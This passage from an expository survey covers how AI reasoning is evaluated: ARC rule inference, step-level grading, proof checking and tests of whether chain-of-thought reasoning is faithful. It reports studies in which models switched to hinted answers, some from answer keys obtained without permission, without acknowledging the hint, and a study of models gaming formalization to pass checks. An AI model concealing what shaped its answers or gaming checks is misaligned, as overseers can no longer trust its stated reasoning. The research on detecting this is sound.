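Gemini's colour codes are an example of this. Sorting shapes by an invisible number is bizarre to a person looking at pictures, but ordering digits is one of the most natural steps for a solver that is given only digits and has to work out "top" and "bottom" from rows. ARC's designer, François Chollet, addresses this by assuming that solvers share certain human starting points, such as objects, counting and simple geometry, and that they should prefer the simplest combination of these that fits. An "unintended" rule is therefore one that departs from the concepts people would use, and it isn't necessarily false.

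The label still matters in practice, because the two rules give different answers when someone recolours the shapes. Beger and colleagues also argue that models need to share people's concepts to explain themselves and work well with people, though they accept that unfamiliar patterns can be useful in fields such as protein research.

On some puzzles, people would disagree about which rule is natural, so a wrong answer is poor evidence of a reasoning failure. *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (2025) describes a puzzle in which blue lines extend across a grid and some red boxes turn blue. The rule could be that a box changes only if a line goes through it, or that any contact with a line is enough. The program's first guess followed one reading and its second guess followed the other.

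People also converge on rules that the designers did not intend. Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, gave 75 ARC puzzles to 260 people, who could try each one up to three times. Supervised participants solved about 90% of the puzzles and online participants about 80%. Many of those who got a puzzle wrong submitted exactly the same wrong grid. Independent slips would rarely produce identical grids, so these people had probably inferred the same unintended rule.

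### Pictures and digits

In the comparison between people and models, the people were given pictures and the models were given digits. People might also have noticed patterns in the digits, but nobody has tested this. Beger and colleagues reply that they are addressing the claim that high scores on the digit version show humanlike abstraction, and that their argument doesn't depend on how people would do with digits. This is a fair defence of their main argument, but it doesn't settle whether the models prefer unintended rules in general or chose them because of the format.

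Results for o3 at medium effort suggest that the input format affects how often it states an unintended rule. Among its stated rules that fit the demonstrations, 34% were unintended with text and no Python, 16% with images and no Python, and 32% with images and Python. The share for images was probably higher with Python because o3 could use it to turn the pictures back into numbers. But without Python, o3 found a fitting rule for only 174 image puzzles, compared with 398 in text, and those 174 may have been the ones where the intended concept was most obvious.

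The team also compared the words people used in their rules with those models used when they answered correctly in the text version. Models more often used words such as "cell", "row" and "value", and people more often used "object", "line" and "square". This fits the claim that people represent the tasks as objects and models represent them as grids, but one would also expect it because people received a picture and models received a table of numbers.

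In a small experiment with a later model, GPT-5.2, researchers tested the effect of the digits directly by replacing them with symbols, so that 0 became an exclamation mark, 1 a question mark and so on. The model's accuracy on ARC's public evaluation puzzles fell from 77% to 63% in one run and from 81% to 67% in another. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor, it fell from 22.5% to 16.8% and from 23.5% to 13.5%. The choice of characters should make no difference to a solver that uses the intended rules, so the team suspects that GPT-5.2 has become too closely adapted to the usual digits and may be using their order. Unfamiliar symbols might also be harder to read or copy accurately. Shuffling which digit stands for which colour would have separated these explanations, because it changes the order but keeps the familiar characters.

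### Rules as programs

The models in the ConceptARC comparison date from 2025, and newer ones have scored almost perfectly on the original ARC. In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) tested five of these newer models on the 400 ARC training puzzles. They asked for a program that carries out the rule, instead of a rule in words, and ran the program on roughly 300 grids. This removes the need for human graders. A program that relied on an accidental feature of the demonstrations would also tend to fail if that feature varied in the new grids.

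They also tested four other uses of the same rule. The models had to judge which of five pairs of grids follow it, create a new pair, repair a damaged pair, and work backwards from an output to a possible input. They tested each use in a separate conversation. The last column of the table is the product of the five success rates, which is the share of puzzles a model would pass on all five uses if the successes were independent.

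| Model | Ordinary puzzle | Program | All five uses | Product of the five rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1% | 79.2% | 58.2% | 40.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 66.8% | 37.6% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2% | 73.6% | 46.6% | 34.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9% | 56.6% | 20.6% | 8.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4% | 64.5% | 38.6% | 20.1% |

The main result is the drop of 25 to 52 points from the ordinary puzzle to all five uses. The last column shows that much of this drop comes from multiplying each model's rates together, as it did with the quartets in the previous section. Every model did better than the product of its rates, as one would expect if some puzzles are easier than others.

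The program column is more informative about rules. Claude's ordinary accuracy exceeds its program score by 21 points, so on at least 21% of its attempts it produced the right grid but not a working program. Kimi has no such gap. Claude and Kimi differed greatly in accuracy on the ordinary puzzles but wrote working programs about equally often, much as o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 stated the intended rule equally often on ConceptARC.

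Writing a program that works on hundreds of grids is also harder than filling in one. The team attributes 84% of the failed programs to a wrong rule because those programs ran but returned at least one wrong grid. A coding mistake can have the same result, so some of those models may have found the right rule.

Using a program doesn't avoid Goodman's problem either. In one puzzle, each row of a three-by-three grid has a single grey cell whose position determines the row's new colour. One collection of extra grids keeps to this size. Another allows wider grids divided into three regions, which extends the demonstrations just as validly. When the researchers switched from the first collection to the second, the success rate of the models' programs fell to about 3%. The rate fell because the second collection required a different rule, which a solver had little reason to infer, and not because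 the models had become worse at finding rules.

Beger and colleagues take the failures across the five uses as a sign that a model can have a rule without being able to use it flexibly. But some of the failures are just unreliability, since a model can also fail when the same use is repeated. They retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles where it had passed all five uses. Testing each use once exposed a failure in 25.5% of trials, and testing a single use five times exposed one in 20.2%.

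PotARCin also compares each model's program with its other answers. Correct programs agreed with 99.1% of the right answers but only 21.1% of the wrong ones. The second figure is almost inevitably low, because a correct program will nearly always disagree with a wrong answer, whatever caused the mistake. The team nevertheless takes it as direct evidence that models contradict rules they have stated correctly. A more useful measure is how often a model with a correct program contradicted it, which was in about 8% of the responses, calculated from the team's figures. It is hard to say whether 8% is unusual, because people who can state a rule also make mistakes in applying it, and the team did not test people on the five uses.

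The results on 50 new puzzles are stronger evidence, because at least some of the models had trained on the public ARC puzzles. Claude solved 64% of the new puzzles in the ordinary form and wrote a working program for 25%. The figures were 45% and 12% for Gemini, and 31% and 14% for GPT-5.4. Each figure comes from only 100 attempts, and the models may have had difficulty writing programs for reasons unrelated to the rule. Even so, on unfamiliar puzzles these models often got one grid right but could not produce a procedure that worked for others like it.

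### Guessing a hidden rule

In some tasks, the answer is the rule itself. In 1960 Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule and asked them to discover it. They could propose other sets of three numbers, and he said whether each one fitted. Many people think of "numbers going up by two", but the rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Six people announced the correct rule on their first attempt, and 21 got there eventually. Because the experimenter can classify any set of three numbers, a solver who guesses "going up by two" can find out that the guess is false by trying 1, 2, 3, which also fits the rule.

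*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on an adapted version of the task, three of them both with and without extended reasoning. The starting numbers were chosen to fit four rules. For example, −9, 55, −71 are all odd, have the largest number in the middle, mix positive and negative numbers, and include a multiple of 3. In each of 45 rounds, the model stated a guess and proposed a test. Another language model judged whether any guess matched the hidden rule. With plain instructions, success ranged from 6% for a small Qwen model without extended reasoning to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

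A game counted as a success even if the model later abandoned the correct guess, so these scores measure whether the model ever stated the rule, not whether it settled on it. They also depend on how well the model gathers evidence. Jhaveri and colleagues report that two instructions encouraging the model to test cases its guess excludes raised average success from 42% to 56%. Those averages match only the six set-ups with extended reasoning. In the other five set-ups, one instruction raised the average from 19% to 25% and the second lowered it to 13%.

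A solver can also state a correct rule without inferring it from the examples. In *Evaluating the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues gave models records of chess, poker, dice and blackjack games that combined ordinary rules with invented ones. Most models stated more than 90% of the ordinary rules correctly and did much worse on the invented ones. A model could state the ordinary ranking of poker hands from memory, so only the invented rules test whether it can infer a rule from the record. On one invented chess rule, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored 55% to 65%, and the corresponding models with extended reasoning scored below 25%. But GPT-4o also judged the stated rules, including its own, and may have favoured descriptions worded like its own.

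In *HERO'S JOURNEY*, Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce the number of rules that fit the examples. In their text adventure, the weapon that defeats a guardian depends on the guardian's class and role. Suppose a player learns only that a ranger who is a prophet requires a large red weapon and that a captain who is a chirurgeon requires a short purple one. The player can't tell whether class or role determines the size. Zheng and colleagues therefore included examples in which one attribute changes and the other stays the same. These examples identify the rule among the kinds the researchers had in mind, although a rule like "grue" would still fit.

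Zheng and colleagues scored how efficiently the player acted on the rule and, separately, whether the player could state it. People outperformed the strongest model by an average of 13% on acting and 30% on stating, though the exact figures are uncertain because only seven people took part. The researchers suspect that the models succeeded partly through clues other than the rule. Alternatively, the models may have used the rule without being able to state it, in which case grading only the stated rules would understate what they had learned.

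## Scoring the steps of the reasoning

A solver can state the right rule and still misapply it, especially in a problem with many steps. Researchers can grade the written working line by line to see where a solution fails. The grades describe the written solution, which may not show how the solver reached the answer.

For this kind of grading, the solver usually has to separate its steps and say which facts each one uses. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Logical Reasoning in LLMs*, grade each step on three criteria:

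- *Validity:* the conclusion follows from the facts that the step names.
- *Relevance:* a later step uses the conclusion.
- *Atomicity:* a single inference is enough to reach the conclusion.

They then calculate how often *every* step of a solution is valid, and do the same for relevance and atomicity.

### A right answer from an invalid step

Suppose that a solver has these five facts and must say whether it follows that Ivo may use the car park:

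- Every nurse has a badge.
- Every nurse is on the payroll.
- Everyone on the payroll may use the car park.
- Everyone with a badge may use the car park.
- Ivo has a badge.

The solver answers "yes" after three steps. The last step counts as relevant because it gives the answer.

| Step | Valid | Relevant | Atomic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ivo has a badge and every nurse has a badge, so Ivo is a nurse. | No | Yes | No |
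| Ivo is a nurse and every nurse is on the payroll, so Ivo is on the payroll. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ivo is on the payroll and everyone on the payroll may use the car park, so Ivo may use it. | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The answer is correct, but only because everyone with a badge may use the car park, a fact the solver never used. The first step is invalid because Ivo could be a porter with a badge. This solution gets full marks for accuracy and 67% for its share of valid steps, and it fails the all-steps-valid criterion. Without the fourth fact, the correct answer would be "no", but the same three steps would still lead the solver to say "yes". Deleting that fact makes the item diagnostic of this mistake.

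The share of valid steps depends on how the investigator divides and marks the solution. If the solver had merged its second and third steps into one, the share would be 50%. If it had added a valid step that it didn't use, the share would be 75%. A stricter marker could reject the second and third steps because they rely on a false conclusion, which would leave no correct steps. The solution as a whole is unsound in all of these cases.

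### Most steps or every step

The all-steps-valid criterion can rank models differently from accuracy. Zhou and colleagues tested several models on four sets of logic problems. The first three rows of the table are for models given worked examples in the prompt, and the last is for a small model that the team trained on solutions written in ordinary language.

| Model | Accuracy on the four tests | All steps valid | All steps relevant | All steps atomic |
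|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% to 99% | 7.6% | 56.2% | 4.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77% to 99% | 13.1% | 33.8% | 5.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41% to 59% | 4.5% | 17.4% | 1.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 57% to 100% | 40.9% | 8.5% | 13.0% |

DeepSeek-R1 was more accurate than the trained Llama on three of the four tests, but the trained Llama wrote fully valid solutions three times as often. Part of the trained Llama's advantage probably comes from practice with the format, since its training solutions spelled out each step. A model can reason well and still fail the validity check if it skips an obvious premise, because a step's validity depends on the facts stated in that step.

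Another AI model, GPT-4.1-mini, graded validity and atomicity. It agreed with human labels on over 98% of 200 steps. If it wrongly rejected 2% of valid steps, it would fail about 18% of perfect ten-step solutions. An error of that size matters when comparing short and long solutions, but it is much too small to explain failure rates near 90%.

Olympiad proofs show the same contrast between steps and solutions. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) contains 200 solutions that three leading models of the time wrote for recent competition problems. Mathematically trained annotators graded all 1,860 steps and marked 58% as correct. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions had no errors.

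Claude makes fewer separate mistakes than its step accuracy suggests, because its errors cluster. If each step had an independent 55% chance of being correct, fewer than 1% of nine-step solutions would be free of errors, compared with 5.6% of Claude's. The marking scheme explains much of this clustering, since the annotators also rejected any step that relied on an earlier mistake. A ten-step proof that goes wrong at step six, and builds every later step on that error, gets 50% of its steps right but contains only one original mistake.

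### Checking steps with a program

A formal proof checker is a program that accepts a step only if it follows from earlier lines by one of a fixed set of rules. It would reject the inference from "Ivo has a badge" to "Ivo is a nurse" however convincing the surrounding prose. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) uses this method to test 24 models. The models write, check and repair proofs in a simple notation that fits in a short prompt. The checker overlooks minor deviations in notation and reports the first substantive error.

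On one proof-writing task, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94%, DeepSeek 3.1 scored 49% and GPT-4.1 scored 35%. The same models scored between 87.6% and 91.5% on MATH 500, which is scored only on final answers. Arkoudas and Batzoglou argue that answer-only tests can overstate performance because models sometimes reach right answers through spurious inferences. But this comparison doesn't show how often that happens, because the two tests contain different problems. Mathematical knowledge helps on MATH 500, while the proof task uses abstract symbols and an unfamiliar notation.

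Arkoudas and Batzoglou also report that models often wrote invalid steps that they correctly rejected when asked about the same inference on its own. Some of these errors must therefore come from difficulty in writing a long proof rather than ignorance of the rule, so the proof can understate the model's competence in the sense used earlier.

Most reasoning is informal, so someone has to translate it into formal notation before a program can check it. One approach is to treat each step of an ordinary solution as a small theorem. *ProofGap* (2026) contains 26,116 such theorems, derived from 3,015 exercises, and uses the proof checker Lean to test whether models can prove them.

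A proof can pass the checker and still be wrong about the original problem if the problem was mistranslated. If someone translates "every nurse has a badge" as "everyone with a badge is a nurse", the invalid step about Ivo becomes valid. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) tested whether models use such mistranslations to make a proof pass. They rarely did when they produced the translation and the proof together, even under conditions designed to encourage it.

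Honest mistranslations are more common. *HyperLogic* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit that found errors in 42.5% of the formal translations in FOLIO, one of the four tests Zhou and colleagues used. Correcting the answer key shifted measured accuracy by 11 to 23 points. For their own benchmark, Zhang and colleagues had two AI agents translate each problem independently. A human expert reviewed both translations even when they gave the same answer, because both agents could have misread the text in the same way.

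*LogicSkills* (2026) scores translation separately. A program checks whether a model's formula is logically equivalent to the intended one, so "no nurse is a porter" and "every nurse is a non-porter" both count as correct. In another task, the model must describe a situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. For the first step about Ivo, a porter with a badge would be such a situation. A model could pass one task and fail the other, and its overall accuracy would not show this.

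### Experts and model judges

People can grade ordinary prose without translating it, but the work is slow. Annotating *Hard2Verify* took over 500 hours including reviews, or at least 16 minutes per step. Experts also agree less about steps than about final answers. In a study of engineering solutions, described below, Fleiss' kappa (a counterpart of Cohen's kappa for more than two graders) was 0.97 for final answers and 0.78 for steps.

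Using a model as the judge is much cheaper. Pandit and colleagues compared 29 such judges with their expert labels. GPT-5 averaged 87% across correct and incorrect steps, while GPT-4.1 averaged 56%, barely better than chance. GPT-4.1's published scores imply that it accepted about 98% of the correct steps but caught only 14% of the incorrect ones, so a judge like it would make nearly every solution look sound.

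### Unsupported steps behind right answers

Researchers who grade steps often report that many flawed solutions end in the right answer. *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) examined tasks in which a model must reason from a text, either by combining facts from several passages or by answering logic questions from exams. It calls a step unfaithful if the step makes claims that the text neither states nor implies. We call such steps unsupported to avoid confusion with faithfulness to the process that produced the answer.

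Human annotators labelled 2,044 steps in 437 solutions from ten models. Of the solutions with at least one unsupported step, 49.5% still reached the correct answer. The share was similar for logic questions (47.3%) and factual questions (51.6%).

The share of all correct answers that rest on unsupported steps could still be far below half. Suppose that 20 out of 100 solutions contain an unsupported step and 10 of those are correct, while 72 of the other 80 are also correct. Then only 10 of the 82 correct answers, or 12%, rest on unsupported steps. The 49.5% figure is also a poor estimate for ordinary use, because Pham and colleagues chose solutions on which three model judges had disagreed, and these probably contain more subtle or debatable errors than usual.

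An unsupported step may also be true. If a passage says that a director was born in Lyon and the question asks for the country, a solver might add from memory that Lyon is in France. Pham and colleagues count outside knowledge as a violation, which makes sense for someone who needs every claim to come from a particular contract or medical record. But such a step is weak evidence of bad reasoning. Reversing an if-then statement is much stronger evidence, and Pham and colleagues label the two differently.

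### Engineering problems, where answers and soundness nearly coincide

In *ENGTRACE*, Gull, Safder and colleagues (2025) found a much closer match between answers and reasoning. Their benchmark, since revised, consists of 150 short programs. Each program generates an engineering problem with new numbers and calculates every intermediate quantity in a reference solution. In a validation study, five models each attempted 60 of these problems. For each of the 300 solutions, three experts graded every step and the final answer, and judged whether the reasoning was sound overall.

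Answer correctness predicted the experts' judgement of soundness with an AUROC of 0.974. AUROC is the same measure as the AUC in the earlier discussion of telltale words. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen sound solution has a better answer grade than a randomly chosen unsound one, with ties counting as half. If answers are graded only as right or wrong, it equals the average of the share of sound solutions with right answers and the share of unsound solutions with wrong answers.

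The experts did find 178 incorrect steps behind correct answers, but 175 of them were calculation slips. As an example of the slips their program detects, Gull and colleagues give a solution that states 0.92979 to the power 2/3 is 0.95300 instead of 0.95263. The difference is 0.04%, and the benchmark accepts final answers within 0.2% of the correct value, so an error this small can carry through to the end without making the answer wrong.

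These results are strong evidence that accuracy was a good proxy for overall soundness on these problems. It would be a poorer proxy for the all-steps-valid criterion, because one invalid step is enough to fail it. The experts could see the final answer when they judged the reasoning, and may have been more lenient when the answer was right.

Step-level checks still revealed differences between models that accuracy did not. Gull and colleagues later tested eleven other models and used a program to recalculate the arithmetic shown in each solution. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 had almost the same answer score (98.8% and 98.7%), but the program flagged a calculation in 0.6% of DeepSeek's correct solutions and 14.3% of Claude's. Claude showed about 1.6 times as many calculations, which is not enough to explain the difference. These slips matter to an engineer who reuses an intermediate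 value, though someone who needs only the final figure could reasonably ignore them.

Accuracy also didn't show how much of a wrong solution was right. Wrong answers from the four lowest-scoring models included about half of the expected intermediate quantities, far more than would match by chance. Up to a quarter of those wrong solutions included all of them. Experts read 137 wrong answers from four models and found that calculation errors were the most common kind for each model, although the weakest model also made many conceptual errors.

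These checks could still miss a misstated rule when the numbers are right. Gull and colleagues took 60 clean solutions and misstated a rule, criterion or formula in each without changing any numbers. Their automatic checks detected none of the changes, and no model judge marked more than about a third of the altered steps as errors. Such mistakes seem to have been rare in the original solutions, since only 3 of the 178 incorrect steps that experts found in solutions with correct answers were something other than a slip. But the team did not test how reliably the experts would notice a misstated rule when all the numbers were right.

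### When a right answer is good evidence

The different results make more sense if we ask how often an unsound solution would happen to give the right answer. Let s be the share of solutions in which every step is valid, and g the probability that an unsound solution gives the right answer. If sound solutions always give the right answer, the share of right answers that come from sound solutions is

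s / (s + (1 − s)g)

The table shows this share for hypothetical solvers that get each step right 90% of the time, independently of the other steps. After a mistake, they guess between two answers, guess among a thousand, or use a template that is right 80% of the time.

| Steps | Sound solutions | Right answers that are sound, two options | Right answers that are sound, a thousand options | Right answers that are sound, 80% template |
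|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 90% | over 99% | 84% |
| 10 | 35% | 52% | over 99% | 40% |
| 20 | 12% | 22% | 99% | 15% |

A right answer is strong evidence of sound steps, even in a long solution, if there are many possible answers and no template. With only two options, that evidence quickly weakens as the number of steps grows. The engineering problems resemble the thousand-option case, since most answers are numbers that a solver is unlikely to reach by chance. The exam questions in *GRACE* have only a few options, and the answer to a question about a passage is often one of a few names in the passage.

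As with the quartets of arithmetic items, giving credit only when a whole group of answers is right makes guessing less likely to succeed, since five yes-or-no questions have 32 possible sets of answers. Zhang and colleagues use a version of this scoring in *HyperLogic*, where each problem has nearly five sub-questions on average. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 92.6% of the sub-questions correctly but got every answer right on only 77.6% of the problems. Scoring whole groups takes less work than grading steps, but it also penalises slips. Of the problems the model failed, 70% had just one wrong sub-answer.

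The number of steps matters in a second way, which depends on whether later steps use earlier results. In a chain of calculations, a substantial early error usually changes the final number, so checking the answer checks all the steps at once. In the engineering benchmark, each additional intermediate quantity raised the odds of a wrong answer by about a fifth, so five more would multiply the odds by roughly 2.6. A yes-or-no conclusion is much less sensitive to such errors. The mistake about Ivo's job affected every later step but left the answer unchanged, because he could use the car park for another reason.

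Even when many answers are possible, a solver with a good template can reach the correct one without sound reasoning. Gull and colleagues cite research on competition mathematics in which as many as half of the models' correct answers rested on erroneous steps, although such answers are hard to guess at random. A solver can often find them from a pattern without proving that the pattern holds. Asked for the sum of the first 100 odd numbers, it might notice that the first few sums, 1, 4, 9 and 16, are squares, and correctly answer 10,000.

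The same habit fails on a problem about dividing a circle into regions. Straight lines join every pair of points on the circle, and the solver has to find the largest number of regions the lines can create inside it. With one to five points, the counts are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. A solver that continues the doubling will answer 32 for six points, but the correct number is 31.

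## Whether stated reasoning shows how the answer was reached

A pupil picks 3.62 over 3.4 and writes "6 tenths is more than 4 tenths, so 3.62 is larger." A teacher can judge from this sentence whether the reasoning is valid and whether the answer follows from it, but not whether the reasoning is faithful, meaning that it produced the answer. The pupil could have picked the longer number and thought of this reason afterwards.

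Whether a stated reason is true, whether the answer follows from it, and whether it describes how the answer was reached are separate questions. "Longer numbers are larger, and 3.62 is longer" contains a false claim, but the answer follows from it, and it may be an honest account of what the pupil did. "Both numbers begin with 3" is true but doesn't establish which number is larger. Grading steps addresses the first two questions. The labels for rules stated on ConceptARC puzzles show how a model reached its answers only if the model used the rules it stated.

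### Judging faithfulness from the text

Many AI models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. For *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected chains that four models wrote for questions on logic, mathematics, biology and common misconceptions. Two experts labelled each chain as faithful or unfaithful.

| | Labelled faithful | Labelled unfaithful |
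|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 605 | 185 |
| Wrong answer | 189 | 204 |

By these labels, 23% of the right answers came with unfaithful reasoning, and 48% of the wrong answers came with faithful reasoning.

The experts could not observe what happened inside the models, so they looked for signs of unfaithfulness in the text, most often a skipped step. They classed 58% of the unfaithful chains as "spurious", a category for gaps, contradictions and irrelevant steps. These flaws bear mainly on whether the reasoning is valid and whether the answer follows from it. A pupil who compares the tenths but writes down only half the working has skipped a step, yet everything on the page may accurately describe what the pupil did. The reported agreement between the experts, a kappa of 0.81 to 0.97, is also inflated, because they had first discussed their disagreements and discarded the cases they couldn't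 resolve.

Shen and colleagues then tested eleven automatic methods against these labels. They scored each method by F1, which combines the share of flagged chains that were unfaithful with the share of unfaithful chains that the method found. A model judge that read the whole chain did best overall, scoring between 42 and 79 out of 100. Methods that altered the chain and checked whether the answer changed usually did worse, although deleting steps beat the judge by 67 to 43 on Gemini's biology answers. The comparison favours the judge because the experts had also worked from the text. If a model settled on its answer first and then wrote a flawless argument for it, the experts and the judge would probably both call the argument faithful, and a method that correctly flagged it as unfaithful would score lower.

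### Deleting and corrupting steps

If the written reasoning produced the answer, changing the reasoning should sometimes change the answer. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, describe several tests of this kind that Lanham and colleagues devised in 2023. The investigator cuts the reasoning off partway, paraphrases it, replaces it with filler or inserts a mistake, then lets the model answer from the altered text. If the investigator changes "7 tenths" to "5 tenths" in the reasoning, a model that relies on that reasoning should give a different answer.

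Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, deleted one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 models and measured the share of deletions that changed the answer, which they call *necessity*. When the models classified reviews as positive or negative, necessity was 0.1% for GPT-5.4 and 88.3% for o4-mini. Basu and Chakraborty describe GPT-5.4's reasoning on this task as decorative and o4-mini's as genuine.

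Necessity can also be low when a model does use its written reasoning. If the reasoning gives two good reasons for an answer, deleting either one leaves the other. The model can also reread the review and replace what is missing. One of Basu and Chakraborty's own experiments suggests that necessity depends on the items. Claude Opus had a necessity of 3% on invented reviews with a single cue and 35% on reviews with conflicting cues, such as terrible acting but a beautiful story. A model that never used its written reasoning should have scored close to zero on both.

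The high necessity figure for o4-mini is doubtful. Basu and Chakraborty also showed each model a single sentence of its reasoning and checked whether it gave its original answer. On the reviews, o4-mini did so only 1.6% of the time, whereas random guessing between the two possible answers would match about half the time. This may be because many replies contained no recognisable answer and were counted as changed, which would also inflate necessity.

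A similar problem affects Kimi-K2.5, which got 79% of the reviews right with written reasoning and 3% without. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that the model can't function without writing out its reasoning. They tried stricter answer formats to rule out a formatting problem, and the score fell to 0%. But guessing would be right about half the time, so it seems more likely that the model failed to reply in a usable form than that it couldn't judge the reviews.

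### Inserting a hint

An investigator can add an influence to the question, rather than alter the reasoning, and see whether the reasoning mentions it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 498 multiple-choice questions to twelve open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters. Each model answered a question first without a hint and then with a hint that pointed to a wrong option. If the model switched to that option, Young counted it as influenced and checked whether its chain of thought acknowledged the hint.

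With Claude Sonnet 4 as the main judge, the acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Young also used a second classifier, which searched the reasoning chains for telltale words and sent those that had none to three other model judges.

| Hint | Influenced answers | Acknowledged, main judge | Acknowledged, second classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
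| A professor favours this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading system expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Answer key obtained without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The professor's opinion has the second-lowest rate in one column and the highest in the other because the two classifiers used different criteria. A chain passes the word search if it mentions the professor, whereas Claude judged whether the reasoning depended on the professor's opinion. The choice of classifier also affects how models rank: Qwen3.5-27B was seventh by Claude's judgement and first by the other classifier.

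Some of the counted answers may not have been influenced by the hint, since small changes in a prompt can make a model switch answers. Young ran each question only once without a hint, so we can't measure this directly. A sixth hint only moved the wrong option to position A, and 186 answers switched to that option, which gives a rough idea of the size of the problem. If 186 of the 650 switches in the first row would have happened anyway, and none of those chains mentioned the hint, the acknowledgement rate among the remaining 464 would be 50%, not 35.5%. The same correction raises the rate for the unauthorised answer key only from 79% to 84%. Hints that rarely work could therefore seem to be acknowledged less often than they are, though this correction doesn't remove the difference between the two hints.

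Absolute rates also vary between studies. Young reports 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, while an earlier study with the same six kinds of hint reported 39%. Young suggests that the newer hints were more explicit, the judge applied a broader criterion, and the model may have changed.

By a rough keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning traces but only 28.6% of their final answers, so the measured rate of acknowledgement also depends on which text the investigator checks. Young suggests that the models systematically suppress the acknowledgement. However, the prompt asked them to select one answer, and a short reply would naturally leave out most of the reasoning. Under either explanation, a user who sees only the final answer misses any acknowledgement left out of it.

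### Holding a solver to its stated rule

A stated rule also predicts later choices. In *When to Call an Apple Red*, Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026) asked 173 people and five vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, how much of an object must be a certain colour before they would call it that colour. The researchers also showed participants and models line drawings with anywhere from none to all of the object coloured, and asked what colour the object was. Someone who states a threshold of 60% should call an apple red if 70% of it is red, and white if only 40% is.

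GPT-5-mini broke its stated rule in nearly 60% of cases on objects with a familiar colour. The paper's title says that people follow their rules, but when about half of an object was coloured, their answers agreed with their stated thresholds only about 30% of the time. People who stated a threshold before seeing the drawings gave an average of 60% but started naming the colour at about 33%. Those who stated one afterwards gave 52% but had switched at about 26%. Agreement stayed above 80% only when Nemitz and colleagues replaced the stated thresholds with ones fitted to people's choices. Agreement with a fitted threshold shows that people chose consistently, but not that they could describe how they chose.

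Nemitz and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to people's tendency to overestimate how much of a scene a colour covers, by 10% to 20% in earlier research. Even adding 20 percentage points only raises 33% to 53% and 26% to 46%, both still below the stated thresholds. The survey didn't collect estimates of coverage, so nobody knows how far these participants overestimated it.

There is stronger evidence that the kind of object affected the models but not the people. When an object's usual colour covered only 20% of it, all five models named that colour in most cases, while about 70% of people's answers were still "white". When the drawing was entirely white, four of the models still named a colour for 15% to 25% of the familiar objects, which people never did. GPT-5-mini estimated the coverage accurately when asked, so misjudging the area doesn't explain why it broke its stated rule. Its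 knowledge of objects' usual colours seems to have influenced its answers, although the rule mentioned only coverage.

The models' thresholds also depended on the picture. Qwen3.5-9B's average threshold for familiar objects rose from 30% when the drawing was white to over 60% when it was fully coloured. The model probably works out a threshold for each picture instead of using a rule it already has.

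### A faithfulness score that follows accuracy

Lanham and colleagues also used a simpler measure that requires no editing of the reasoning. A model answers each question once with written reasoning and once without, and U is the share of questions on which the two answers match. The researchers treat a match as a sign that the model would have given that answer anyway and added the reasoning afterwards, so they take a high U to indicate unfaithful reasoning.

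A model that always answers A has a U of 100%, and so does one that always answers correctly. To correct for a tendency to choose particular letters, Bentham and colleagues divide U by N, the share of questions on which the model gives the same letter after the options are shuffled. Across the models and benchmarks they tested, a linear fit on accuracy explained 74% of the variation in the corrected measure, but only 2.5% of the variation in U. They therefore doubt that the corrected measure is a valid test of faithfulness.

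A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a solver knows the answers to a share p of four-option questions, with or without written reasoning, and guesses on the rest. Then

U = p + (1 − p)/4

which is also the solver's accuracy. After shuffling, the solver picks the same letter a quarter of the time, whether it knows the answer or guesses, so N is 1/4. U/N is then exactly four times the accuracy. Nothing in the calculation depends on whether the written reasoning is faithful.

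Real models often answer better after reasoning in writing, so the relationship is looser in practice. A correlation with accuracy doesn't refute the measure, because more capable models may need their written reasoning less. But before concluding that one model is less faithful than another, a researcher should compare them on questions they answer equally well without written reasoning. The same precaution applies to deletion tests, since a model that can answer without written reasoning will tend to give the same answer when a step is deleted.

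Among Young's twelve models, the more accurate ones acknowledged hints more often (a correlation of about 0.69, calculated from the published figures). More accurate models therefore tend to look more faithful on the hint test but less faithful on the corrected matching measure.

### Full marks for a worthless explanation

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can*, score faithfulness from the wording of an explanation. Every explanation gets one point, and it gets another point for each of these features:

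- It repeats at least 30% of the question's keywords.
- It contains the solver's answer.
- Consecutive steps have a word overlap of at least 0.3.
- It contains a word such as "because" or "therefore".

Suppose the question is "Which number is larger, 3.7 or 3.62?" and a pupil answers 3.62, with this explanation:

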